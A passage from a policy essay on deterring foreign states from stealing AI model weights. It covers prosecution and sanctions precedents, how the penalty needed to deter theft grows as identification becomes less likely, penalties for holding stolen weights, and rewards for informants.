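A foreign state's hackers are harder to bring to trial, but investigators can sometimes identify them without finding what they took. In 2017 intruders stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax. In February 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of China's military, after tracing the attack through 34 servers in nearly 20 countries. Officials said then that they had seen no sign of anyone using the data. The evidence for the charges came from the intrusion itself, which is another reason for an AI developer to save its logs on the first day. The charges took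 two and a half years, though, and none of the four appears to have faced trial.

Sanctions need less proof than a prosecution, and the government can apply them to people it can't arrest. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened in July to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built models on "theft". Bessent said officials were finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk supports sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation itself, and argues that the government already has the legal powers it needs. However, anyone can query the suspect models in that dispute, and some are free to download. Officials would not be able to examine a stolen model that a state used only in private.

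Deterrence weakens quickly as identification gets less likely. If a state values a stolen model at $1 billion and expects a 50% chance that investigators will identify it as the thief, the penalty has to cost it more than $2 billion to make the theft not worth the risk. If the chance is 10%, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion, which a government might not be willing to impose, especially on a country that could retaliate. States also care about things other than money, so the penalty needed could be higher or lower.

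A government that threatens to punish only visible misuse gives the thief a reason to keep the model private or save it for a war, when sanctions will worry him less. It would do better to threaten the same penalty for taking or holding the weights as for misusing them, and to offer a smaller penalty to a holder who hands over every copy. Inspectors couldn't confirm that no copies remained, so the offer would suit a frightened insider better than a state.

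Rewards for informants could improve the chance of identifying the thief, because someone knows where the stolen copy is. The State Department already offers up to $10 million for information about foreign-state hackers who attack American critical infrastructure. An explicit reward for information about stolen weights would cost nothing until someone provided useful information, and it would give every accomplice a reason to talk for as long as the thief kept the copy.
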